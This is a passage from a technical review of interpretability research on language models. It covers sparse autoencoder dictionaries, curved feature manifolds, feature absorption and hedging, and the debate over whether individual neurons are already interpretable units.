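A quantity with many values offers a better test. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, not characters, so it has to count the characters in the current line and compare that count with the length of earlier lines.

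In a dictionary of 10 million latents, the team found ten that track the character count. Their ranges overlap, and usually two are active at once. For example, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. Together, the ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

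Removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in this subspace with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

The model also appears to operate on the curve as a whole. It represents the line width on a second curve, and an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) rotates the two so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest just before the line is full, whatever its width. This would not work in one dimension, because a linear map could only rescale or shift the count, and the product of count and width would keep growing instead of peaking at the line's end.

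This is stronger evidence for groups than the weekday circle, because ordinary text produces points along the whole curve and the model's computation depends on the curve's shape. Gurnee and colleagues still treat the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They used the latents to find the curve, and the ten latents recur in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to line width. The description in terms of latents is more complex, because it turns one rotation of the curve into many interactions between separate pieces.

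### Why dictionaries use many latents for one curve

The L1 penalty favors many latents even for a simple circle. Suppose that *n* columns of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Two neighboring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly. If we ignore shrinkage, their average total activity is

tan(π/*n*) / (π/*n*).

When evenly spaced latents of unit length represent points on a unit circle, the average L1 penalty is 1.65 for three latents, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for twenty-four. Adding latents keeps lowering the penalty toward 1 without reaching it, even though three already reproduce the circle perfectly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this effect in training, where the loss on a circle kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of latents.

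Michaud and colleagues worried that wide dictionaries would subdivide common curved features instead of learning rare features. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)), and *n* latents reduce the loss on a curved feature in proportion to *n*^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the share of latents that find new features shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows. In a simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, real autoencoders stopped gaining from extra latents early on. Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine which case language models resemble.

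Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve:

- **Capture:** the same small group of latents fires along the whole curve, with no more latents than the curve's subspace has dimensions.
- **Shattering:** nearly separate sets of latents fire in different regions.
- **Dilution:** the sets overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole curve.

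On artificial data with known curves and surfaces, TopK dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active latents. They shattered the shapes when very few latents could fire and diluted them when more than about four could.

The team then trained dictionaries of five designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and analyzed only those that explained over 85% of the variance. For concepts such as days, colors, temperatures and years, accuracy kept improving as the team added latents, well past the number of dimensions each concept occupies. The dictionaries had therefore spread each concept across more latents than it has dimensions.

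Individual latents had what neuroscientists call tuning curves, each responding most strongly to certain values and less to nearby ones. Among the latents for years, some carried information about the decade and others fired on years ending in a particular digit. The dictionaries preserve the shape, but no single latent reveals it. This doesn't prove that the network treats the shape as a unit, because a sparsity penalty would favor extra latents for any set of points along a curve.

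### What dictionaries leave out

All the latents together do not reproduce an activation exactly. Gao and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant best fit reconstruction error as a function of dictionary width, which suggests that some error would remain at any width. They proposed that activations may contain a dense component, such as random noise, which many latents would have to represent at once.

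A sparse dictionary would fail on such a component. Suppose the component consists of 100 independent, normally distributed random numbers, and only one latent may fire per input. The component can point in any direction in 100 dimensions, so the dictionary needs a column near every possible direction. Even with well-placed columns, the remaining error falls roughly as *m*^(−2/99) for *m* latents. Doubling the number of latents reduces the error by about 1.4%, and halving the error takes about 800 trillion times as many latents. On a graph, such a slow decline would be hard to tell from a constant. A dictionary with 200 columns, one for each end of each axis, would reproduce the component exactly, but 100 latents would be active on every input.

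Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of the activation that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct, which they call "dark matter", in models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They fitted a matrix to predict this remainder, **x** − **x̂**, from the activation **x**. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, with lower figures for wider dictionaries. Some of this predictability is expected, because if the dictionary lacks a latent for a feature, that feature's whole contribution goes into the remainder, where a linear map can recover it. An omitted dense subspace would be predictable for the same reason, so a high percentage could come from either kind of omission.

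In middle layers, at a fixed number of active latents, the part that the matrix could not predict barely changed in size as dictionaries widened, so nearly all the improvement came from the predictable part. A new dictionary trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Using a stronger encoder with the same columns hardly reduced the unpredictable part. Both parts affected the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

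Engels and colleagues extrapolate these trends and expect some predictable error to remain even in very wide dictionaries, as it would if activations contained a dense component. As one remedy, they suggest giving the dictionary a separate dense channel with a few dimensions, so that the description would contain a whole subspace as well as single directions. The source of the unpredictable error remains unknown. Shi and colleagues note that predictable structure in the remaining error and a constant in a fitted curve are different properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

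### Finding the groups

If the units are groups, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Clustering latents with similar decoder columns revealed the calendar circles, but this method can fail because latents that together capture a subspace may have perpendicular columns, as may latents for distant parts of the same curve.

Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents fire together instead. They set *s*ᵢ to 1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it is silent, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

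probability of **s** ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ).

The first sum covers every pair of latents. The numbers *h*ᵢ account for how often each latent fires overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for the others. This link is positive for latents that capture a curve together and strongly negative for latents that shatter it, since each of these fires only where the others don't. A strong link of either sign is therefore a reason to put two latents in the same group.

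In a test with nine latents, three each for colors, days and temperatures, these links clearly separated the three concepts, while similarity between columns did not. A simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, also worked. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still regard grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

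If the group is the unit, a latent can fail to be atomic because it is a fragment of something larger. This is true of a latent for 35 to 55 characters, whereas the Einstein latent may break down into simpler features. The fragment's exact position may also be arbitrary, since eight evenly spaced columns would cover a circle equally well after a rotation by any angle. Only the circle and its plane could then be unique, and widening the dictionary from 8 latents to 24 would reveal no new features. An intervention would have to move the activation along the curve, because switching off one latent could push it to a position that the network never uses.

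The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues doesn't cover a unit that forms a full circle around the origin. Atomic features are never negative, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, and a full circle needs at least three. But any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the theory's requirement that atoms be well separated whenever two or more can be active at once. The theory therefore allows at most two atoms in any one plane.

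## The case that neurons are already the right units

Researchers who look for a network's units in a dictionary, whether as single latents or groups, assume that the network's features don't line up with its neurons. Cammarata helped find the early evidence for this assumption but now thinks that researchers, Cammarata included, misread it. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's neurons and their circuits directly, without first training a second model to untangle them.

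The dispute is about why one neuron responds to several things. If the cause is superposition, many other groupings of features would have worked about as well, so an analyst learns almost nothing from which features share a neuron. The grouping is informative if neurons instead combine related things.

### Rereading InceptionV1

Much of the early evidence came from the image model InceptionV1. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret. Designers of later networks made changes to help deep layers learn. With these changes and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

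The result shows that a network of this size can do the job with readable neurons. But the improved network is not the one that inspired the theory, so we can't tell from its neurons what the original ones were doing. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons through training. They expanded to respond to things related to what they already responded to, rather than to unrelated things.

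Comparing networks of different sizes tests superposition more directly. If a shortage of neurons makes unrelated features share them, neurons in smaller networks should respond to more unrelated features. Cammarata trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is evidence that networks don't pack features together arbitrarily, but it is compatible with some overlap between features, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also placed correlated features close together when they ran short of dimensions. It also doesn't show how a small network distinguishes one kind of car from another. If it uses the combined activity of several coarse neurons, no single neuron represents a specific kind of car.

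The essay also revisits two well-known examples. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They assumed that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the same structure. The other example is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost any two images have something in common, so this explanation would be more convincing if the neuron also fired on V shapes that aren't part of cats or cars.

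### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find that it responds to a pair of letters and a seemingly unrelated phrase.

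Concepts related to a neuron's main one are more visible in its weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. The Titanic neuron often fires where the next word is "boat", but a tool that examined only the preceding text did not reveal this connection.

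Shone and Dunlap describe a harder case, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John". It does so for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output. An analyst who wants to know why the model wrote "John" can treat this as one function, but an analyst monitoring the model for hacking can't, because the neuron also fires on questions about the Bible.

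### From 0 out of 14 to 90%

In 2023, neurons had looked far less interpretable than latents. Bricken and colleagues scored both on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

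The new audit covers Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model. Like many recent models, it has neurons whose activations can be negative. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, and its activation is

*u* · *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

The activation is close to zero when *g* is well below zero, and close to *u* · *g* when *g* is large. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector **w** to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts **w**. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and assesses each one separately.

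Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

These figures are preliminary and depend on how one counts. Including weaker activations makes a neuron seem to have more jobs, though mostly related ones. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons, judged by their strong activations, were not arbitrary mixtures. The count also changes if the analyst treats similar idioms in two languages as one thing. Assessing poles separately yields more clean units, because a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two. Cammarata regards the 90% as a broad indication and gave a number at all because early readers felt lost without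 one.

The 2023 and 2026 results are hard to compare. The rubric measured whether a person could explain units in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and the audit used a different model, better tools and a different question. The improvement could come from any of these differences. The audit also doesn't score latents, so it can't show whether the gap between neurons and latents has closed.

### Critical activations and modes

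Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported more detailed measurements in November 2026 from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many small MLPs (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them.

To find which activations matter, they first kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. An arbitrary set of axes would probably not give this result, because after a random rotation the activations' coordinates would be roughly normally distributed, and the largest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the squared length.

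The team also compared each neuron's activations across many tokens and found that most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The team set out to explain these critical activations.

To find out what a neuron does when it fires strongly, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They call this set of connections a subcircuit, and they clustered each neuron's subcircuits into modes, each a distinct computational role. Two passages with little in common can belong to the same mode if the same neurons are involved in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

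The experiment included random directions as a baseline. Clustering always simplifies, so if random directions also had only a few modes each, the small number found for neurons would be a result of the method, not evidence that neurons are special.

### How well descriptions predict a neuron

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. In one of several tests of the descriptions, a second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

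A judge needs only a rough idea of a neuron's topic to tell most random text from passages that make the neuron fire. The test can also overlook a second kind of text that the neuron responds to. Suppose that half the passages make the neuron fire and that the description doesn't cover 10% of those. A judge that misses that 10% but classifies every other passage correctly would still score 95%.

In a stricter test, the model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. The team replaced the real activations with these estimates and measured how much this reduced the damage caused by switching the neuron off. Where activations were high, the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test measures how well the description predicts the strength of the neuron's firing, and it weights errors by their effect on the model. The agents could also write text that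 activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions identify something that excites a neuron, though not everything that does.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Sparse activity makes neurons easier to study only if the number that must be kept is manageable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

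| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues described an activation with 32 to 128 latents. The comparison is rough because a dictionary loses part of the activation, but thousands of readable neurons per layer still make a long explanation.

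The list may be much shorter for a single behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace the circuits behind particular outputs. This is consistent with the counts above, because a circuit for one behavior can leave out neurons used only for other behaviors.

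The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share they kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

The router may also explain some of the cleanness. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons have few chances to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router. They have not checked this in the model from the Goodfire study, where routing depends less on the token. The objection doesn't apply to Qwen3-32B, which is dense and has no router. The 90% estimate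 has not yet been tested.

### Other replies

Several researchers think the essay claims too much. In the replies that *Media Monitor* summarizes, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his complaint that it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

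testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire team used. A neuron that looks clean on ordinary text might behave differently on gibberish, on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such cases matter because researchers want interpretability to warn them about unexpected behavior.

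Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Support from outside Goodfire therefore carries extra weight. It includes the work of Arora and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which found neurons useful for detecting hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

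### Combinations and the residual stream

A neuron can be interpretable without being a complete unit. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could interpret the individual neurons, but the fact depended on their combination. Someone who wanted to remove the fact, or count how many facts the model knows, would need to work with groups of neurons.

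MLP neurons also provide no basis for the residual stream, which most of the dictionaries discussed so far decompose. The stream contains the outputs of attention heads and each token's initial vector as well as the neurons' contributions. One could describe the neurons' share as a sum of their output vectors. Shone and Dunlap support this approach by showing, partly through experiments that moved outputs between layers, that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

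The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors form an overcomplete dictionary. These vectors come from the network's own weights, and the neurons' recorded activations specify one exact code, so there is no need to choose a width or sparsity penalty. But a later layer receives only the sum of the outputs from earlier neurons and attention heads. Many combinations of these outputs could produce the same sum, and the later layer would respond to all of them identically. The features it uses may therefore be directions to which many neurons contribute, even if each of those neurons has a single clear function.

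## Whether the training objective rewards the true features

Even if a network has atomic features, training will find them only if a dictionary of those features has a lower loss than the alternatives. Nobody can check this in a real network, because its true features are unknown. Researchers instead compare the losses of different dictionaries on artificial data built from known features. In many of these tests, a dictionary with mixed or fragmented latents has a lower loss than a dictionary of the true features. Researchers also look for the same errors in dictionaries trained on language models. The sparsity penalty causes some of the errors and the reconstruction term causes others, so adjusting the strength of the penalty can't remove them all.

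### Two clusters and a thousand latents

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) constructs a simple case of splitting. The data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Each point is **µ** or −**µ**, where **µ** is a vector of length 2, plus random noise with variance 1 in every direction. The clusters barely overlap, so the natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing toward each cluster's center.

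They compared the best dictionary of this kind with an untrained one of 1,000 latents. They drew each latent's direction at random from the data distribution and gave all the latents the same threshold. For each penalty weight λ, they tuned only the encoder's overall scale. The random dictionary had the lower total loss at every λ for which the two-latent dictionary fired on at least 2% of points. Because they estimated the losses for unlimited data, a larger training set would not change the result.

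Noise explains this result, because it contributes 100 of a point's average squared length of 104. The two columns of the natural dictionary lie on a single line, so they can't reduce the average squared error below 99. A thousand random columns cover many more directions, and one of them is usually close enough to the point to reduce that error to about 94, even if only the best-matching latent may fire. A strict limit on the number of active latents therefore doesn't favor the natural dictionary either.

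The random latents still carry some information about the clusters. If a latent's threshold lets it fire on 3% of the points in the cluster its direction came from, it fires on only about 0.4% of the points in the other cluster. Many latents would each respond to a small, seemingly arbitrary part of one cluster. The autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained with many latents on this data also used many of them.

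This is an extreme case because there is so much noise. With less noise, extra latents would help less, but they would still have some variation to reconstruct as long as the points within a cluster differ. A real dictionary also has other features to represent, and a latent used for noise is not available for those.

### Name order and overlooked names in GPT-2

The cluster example came from an observation in GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". One of the attention heads that copy the correct name uses, among other things, whether that name came first or second in the sentence.

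Name order is a single yes-or-no property, but dictionaries trained on these sentences spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same name order. The groups mostly didn't overlap, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them. Dictionaries from other random seeds and training sets contained similar latents more often than expected by chance, so overfitting was not the only cause.

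Features with longer vectors also had an advantage in the same head. Its activations represent both the name to predict and the repeated name, and removing either one changed the model's preference for the correct answer by about the same amount. The vectors for the names to predict were slightly longer on average. Across a wide range of settings, with up to 8,192 latents, the best dictionaries had a matching latent for 85% of the 216 names when they were the name to predict, but no dictionary had one for more than 22 of them when they were the repeated name.

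To test whether length was responsible, Makelov and colleagues gradually subtracted the vectors for the names the model had to predict. As these vectors shrank, the dictionaries found more of the repeated names. Squared error explains the direction of the effect, because omitting a feature whose vector is twice as long adds four times as much to the loss. The loss doesn't account for a feature's importance to the model's output.

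### Why a general latent falls silent

Absorption, in which a specific latent represents a general feature on some inputs in place of the general feature's own latent, can occur even when there is no noise and the dictionary has a latent for every feature. Suppose a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and a child feature is present on 5%, always with the parent. Their directions, **p** and **c**, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then **p** on 20% of inputs and **p** + **c** on 5%.

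With one latent for each feature, the average L1 penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. Now move an amount *d* of the parent's direction into the child's column, where *d* is between 0 and 1. When both features are present, the parent latent needs to supply only the remaining 1 − *d*:

(1 − *d*)**p** + (**c** + *d***p**) = **p** + **c**.

The reconstruction is still exact. If we count the coefficients in this equation, their sum has fallen from 2 to 2 − *d*, so the average penalty falls by *d* times the probability that both features are present, or 0.05*d*. Scaling the child's column back to length 1 takes away part of this gain, because the child latent must then fire at √(1 + *d*²) instead of 1. The actual reduction is

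0.05 × (1 + *d* − √(1 + *d*²)).

The average penalty falls from 0.30 by 0.019 at *d* = 0.5 and by 0.029, to about 0.27, at *d* = 1. The reduction keeps growing up to *d* = 1, where the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. An L0 penalty doesn't fall until *d* reaches 1, when the average number of active latents drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

The encoder can easily produce this behavior. If the parent latent's encoder row is **p** − *d***c**, the latent fires at 1 when the parent is alone and at 1 − *d* when the child is also present. Its decoder column is still exactly **p**, so someone who looked only at the column would think the latent represented the parent correctly.

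Variation in strength limits absorption but doesn't prevent it. If the child's strength is always 1 and the parent's varies between 0.5 and 1.5, the reconstruction stays exact up to *d* = 0.5. The L1 penalty still falls by 0.019, even though the parent latent now fires on almost every input that contains the parent.

Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption, confirmed the prediction by training an autoencoder with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, at the same frequencies as above, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The other two features were unaffected. The L1 weight was only 0.00003, so absorption doesn't require a strong penalty.

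### The "S" latent that is silent on "short"

The same team looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a spelling task. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, then had it predict the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the word's activation and found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

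At layer 3, one latent seemed to represent words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its column had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction.

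To find out whether the model used this contribution, the researchers switched latents off and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter changed. On "short", the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent's column, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the "S" component of a latent that an analyst would have labeled only "short".

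Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases automatically. For each letter, they identified the main latents, including any useful splits, such as separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents. Such a word counted as a case of absorption if one other latent had a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest, and that latent's column had a similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that met these conditions.

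Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for two other small models. The rate was higher for wider and sparser dictionaries. Dictionaries with few active latents tended to have letter latents that missed many words but rarely fired on the wrong ones, while those with many active latents had the opposite problem. No dictionary detected first letters as well as the probe did.

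The metric doesn't work after layer 17 because attention has by then copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so switching off latents at the original word has little effect. It also misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature. The researchers therefore expect it to underestimate absorption.

The automatic count could also be too high. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, about one in eight random columns would have a similarity above 0.025 with a given probe, so that threshold excludes little. The count also omits the step of removing the probe's direction from the column. A latent for a whole word might pass only because switching it off stops the model from recognizing the word, and therefore its first letter.

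### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied in *Feature Hedging*. When there are more features than latents, each latent would ideally represent a single feature. But if that feature is correlated with one that has no latent of its own, the latent also includes part of the second feature.

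The previous example shows why. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent for the parent and child. If its column is **p**, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child, which leaves an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the column slightly toward **c** adds a small error when the parent is alone but reduces the error by more when both are present. The average error is lowest when the column contains about 0.24 units of **c** for each unit of **p**.

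| Latents for the pair | Columns, before scaling to length 1 | Average squared error | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **p**; **c** | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | **p**; **p** + **c** | 0 | 0.271 |
| 1 | **p** | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 1 | **p** + 0.24**c** | 0.038 | 0.255 |

The researchers trained an autoencoder on these frequencies, and it learned almost this mixture, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent and the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. In this example, some mixing lowers the loss for every λ below 2, and at λ = 2 the latent would no longer fire on the parent alone.

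The result depends on how the features are related. When the second feature could also occur alone but was more common alongside the first, the latent mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty and represented only the first under a stronger one. When the second feature was less common alongside the first, the latent included a negative amount of it, and strengthening the penalty made no difference. When the two were independent, the latent represented only the first, but the decoder's constant offset contained some of the second. With a latent for each feature, the autoencoder learned both correctly in the two cases of simple correlation, but a parent and child feature would then be subject to absorption.

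To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both the enlarged dictionary and the original on the same text. If the old latents had included parts of the features that the new latents represent, those parts should move out of the old latents' decoder columns. The team measured how much of the change in the old columns lay along the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They examined only the decoder because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder row but not its decoder column.

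In Gemma-2-2B, they found much more hedging in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but the measure stayed above zero at every width up to 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to respond to references to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose column changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

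A score above zero isn't conclusive evidence of hedging. Trained columns tend to point in directions where activations vary most, so changes in old columns might overlap with new columns more than with random directions even if no features were mixed. The decline with width is better evidence because the theory predicts it.

A narrow dictionary mixes correlated features because it lacks latents for some of them, while a wide one has more specific latents that can absorb general ones. Peng and colleagues found that general latents return in very wide dictionaries, but they had also allowed more latents to be active.

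### Too few or too many active latents

The number of active latents can cause mixing even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* reports an experiment on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and latents for common features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

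Too low an L0 has much the same effect as too narrow a dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has latents for features A and B, but the L0 limit allows only one latent to fire per input. The latent for A fires equally often on inputs with A alone and on inputs with both A and B. If the column for A's latent represents only A, the squared error is 0 on the first kind of input and 1 on the second, an average of 0.5. Tilting the column about 32 degrees toward B lowers the average to 0.19.

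The sign of the mixing matches the sign of the correlation, as it does in hedging. In a smaller experiment where the correct L0 was 2, reducing it to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing. Latents gained positive amounts of features that tended to occur with their own, and negative amounts of features that tended not to.

When L0 is too high, the constraint no longer selects a single solution. If an input contains only feature A but two latents may fire, two columns at 45 degrees to either side of A can reconstruct the input as accurately as one column aligned with A. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty on total activity, so its loss is the same in both cases.

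These results suggest that an L0 somewhat above the true value does less harm than one below it. But the true value is unknown for a language model, and it probably varies from one input to the next. Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given L0 is also risky, because if that L0 is too low, mixtures of features reconstruct activations better than the true features do.

### Nested dictionaries

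Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption because each nested group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* either fixes the group sizes before training or draws them at random for each batch.

Suppose the smallest group in the parent and child example contains only the parent latent. If that latent is inactive whenever the child is present, the group reconstructs nothing on those inputs, and its average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The L1 penalty on the full dictionary falls by only 0.029λ, so full absorption now lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

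But the smallest group is a very narrow dictionary, so its error is lowest when the parent latent includes some of the child. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka training exchanges absorption for hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder row and hedging adds some, so a suitable balance might cancel the two errors.

They tested this by giving each group's reconstruction error its own weight. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller group produced a nearly perfect dictionary. They then trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents, divided into five nested groups, on Gemma-2-2B. Giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary and one without nesting. But no single set of weights can correct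 every family of features, because the right weights depend on how often each parent and its children occur.

Nesting also has drawbacks. The autoencoder must compute several reconstructions for each activation, and the Matryoshka dictionary explained less variance than BatchTopK in the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that latents within a group can still be redundant or combine several concepts.

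Their remedy uses each latent's effect on the language model's next-token loss, which the usual training loss doesn't measure. After training a Matryoshka dictionary, they estimate this effect for each latent in the smallest group. They keep the encoder rows of the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, reset everything else, and train again. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds. This method favors latents that affect the model's predictions over those that only help reconstruct activations. But it requires repeated training, and it could select a mixture of two important features as easily as either feature alone.

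### Trees of latents

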